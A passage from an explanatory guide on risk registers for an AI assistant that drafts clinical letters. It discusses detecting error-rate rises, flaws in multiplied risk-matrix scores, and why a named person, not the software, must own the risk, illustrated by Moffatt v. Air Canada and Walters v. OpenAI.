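The likelihood in the first column is that of important errors in records, not of injuries to patients. An error may cause no harm, because a later doctor may spot a wrong dose or the patient may know better. The clinics do not yet know how often an error leads to harm. The medical director should have staff follow up the errors they find, and should not enter a guess that later readers might mistake for a measurement.

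Because a model update leaves some residual risk, the clinics should also record how small a rise in the error rate their test can reliably detect. At an error rate of 1%, a test of 2,000 letters should find 20 with invented statements, but chance alone could easily produce anything from about 11 to 29. If the rate rose to 2%, the expected number would be 40, and the clinics would almost certainly notice. If it rose to only 1.2%, the expected number would be 24, and they would probably miss the change, although it would mean another 100 letters with invented statements each year.

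The medical director chooses the second check on clinical letters over the restriction. The choice depends on how the director weighs 1,000 hours of staff time and about 16 remaining errors, and another director could reasonably decide differently. The director could sensibly add a condition that the clinics will restrict the assistant if the test with planted errors shows the second reviewer catches few of the first reviewer's misses.

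### Multiplied scores and coloured matrices

Many registers replace the lines for likelihood and severity with scores from 1 to 5. The assessor multiplies the two scores and looks up the result on a risk matrix, a grid whose cells run from green through yellow to red.

The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of likelihood and severity has no clear meaning. Suppose one risk has a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4, and another has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5. The products are 12 and 10, so the first risk ranks higher. If the clinics had labelled the worst severity 10 instead of 5, the severities would be in the same order, but the second product would be 20 and the ranking would reverse.

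The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the mathematical objections in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). One is that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. If the clinics' third level of likelihood covers 10 to 100 cases a year, the matrix would show no benefit from a safeguard that cut the number of invented statements reaching patients' records from 30 to 15 a year, but it would show a benefit from one that cut the number from 11 to 9. Real schemes can have even wider bands. For 50,000 letters, Khlaaf's "occasional" would cover anything from 50 to 5,000 cases a year. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

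A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose level 2 likelihood means 1 to 10 cases a year, level 3 means 10 to 100, and level 4 severity means a loss of £10,000 to £100,000 per case.

| | Cases a year | Loss per case | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 11 | £11,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | £121,000 |
| Risk B | 9 | £90,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | £810,000 |

The clinics would deal with Risk A first, although Risk B costs nearly seven times as much. Cox showed that this kind of error is worst when more frequent events tend to be less severe, which is common in practice. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would be better.

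The reasons for keeping matrices are mostly practical. A team can fill one in during a single meeting, without data, and disagreements about where to place a risk often reveal that people are imagining different events. A director with 60 entries to read also needs some way to decide which ten to read first. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind each rating. He also worked out rules that prevent the worst errors, such as never placing a red cell directly beside a green one.

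The clinics could therefore use a matrix to decide which entries to examine first, then use the register's figures to choose between safeguards. Where they have no figures, a range such as "between 1 and 10 a year", with written reasons, is more useful than a score of 2 because the next assessor can check it. There is little reason to multiply the scores, even as a shortcut, because the product doesn't measure anything and a grid can show both ratings without it.

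### Why the software cannot own the risk

The last line of each entry names a person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to assign responsibility for a false statement to the software that generated it.

After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused the application.

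Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

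The chatbot would fail the owner test as well as the legal one. It could not withdraw itself from the website, pay for a check on its answers or compensate a customer. The same is true of the clinics' assistant. If the register named "the AI system" as the owner, nobody would be responsible for deciding whether about 16 errors a year is acceptable.

A US ruling the following year had a different outcome but did not make the software responsible either. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings that it could make mistakes. The journalist soon found that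 the story was false and never published it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he could not recover damages.

Both decisions were made at the lowest level, under different laws, so they do not establish a general rule. But the facts suggest that the clinics should worry about Moffatt's case. Moffatt relied on an answer that a company presented as its own, and a patient who receives a letter from a clinic is in much the same position. The journalist, by contrast, was using a general-purpose tool with warnings and had reason to doubt its answer. A printed warning that the clinic's letter may contain errors would help little, because the family doctor has to act on what the letter says. The clinics also should not assume that they could pass a claim on to the model's developer, which did not choose to put the model's drafts into medical records.

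Liability is still separate from ownership. The owner decides how much risk to accept and what to spend on reducing it before a court ever has to decide who pays for any harm. The reviewer who signs each letter should not be the owner, because a reviewer cannot fund a second check or take the assistant out of use.
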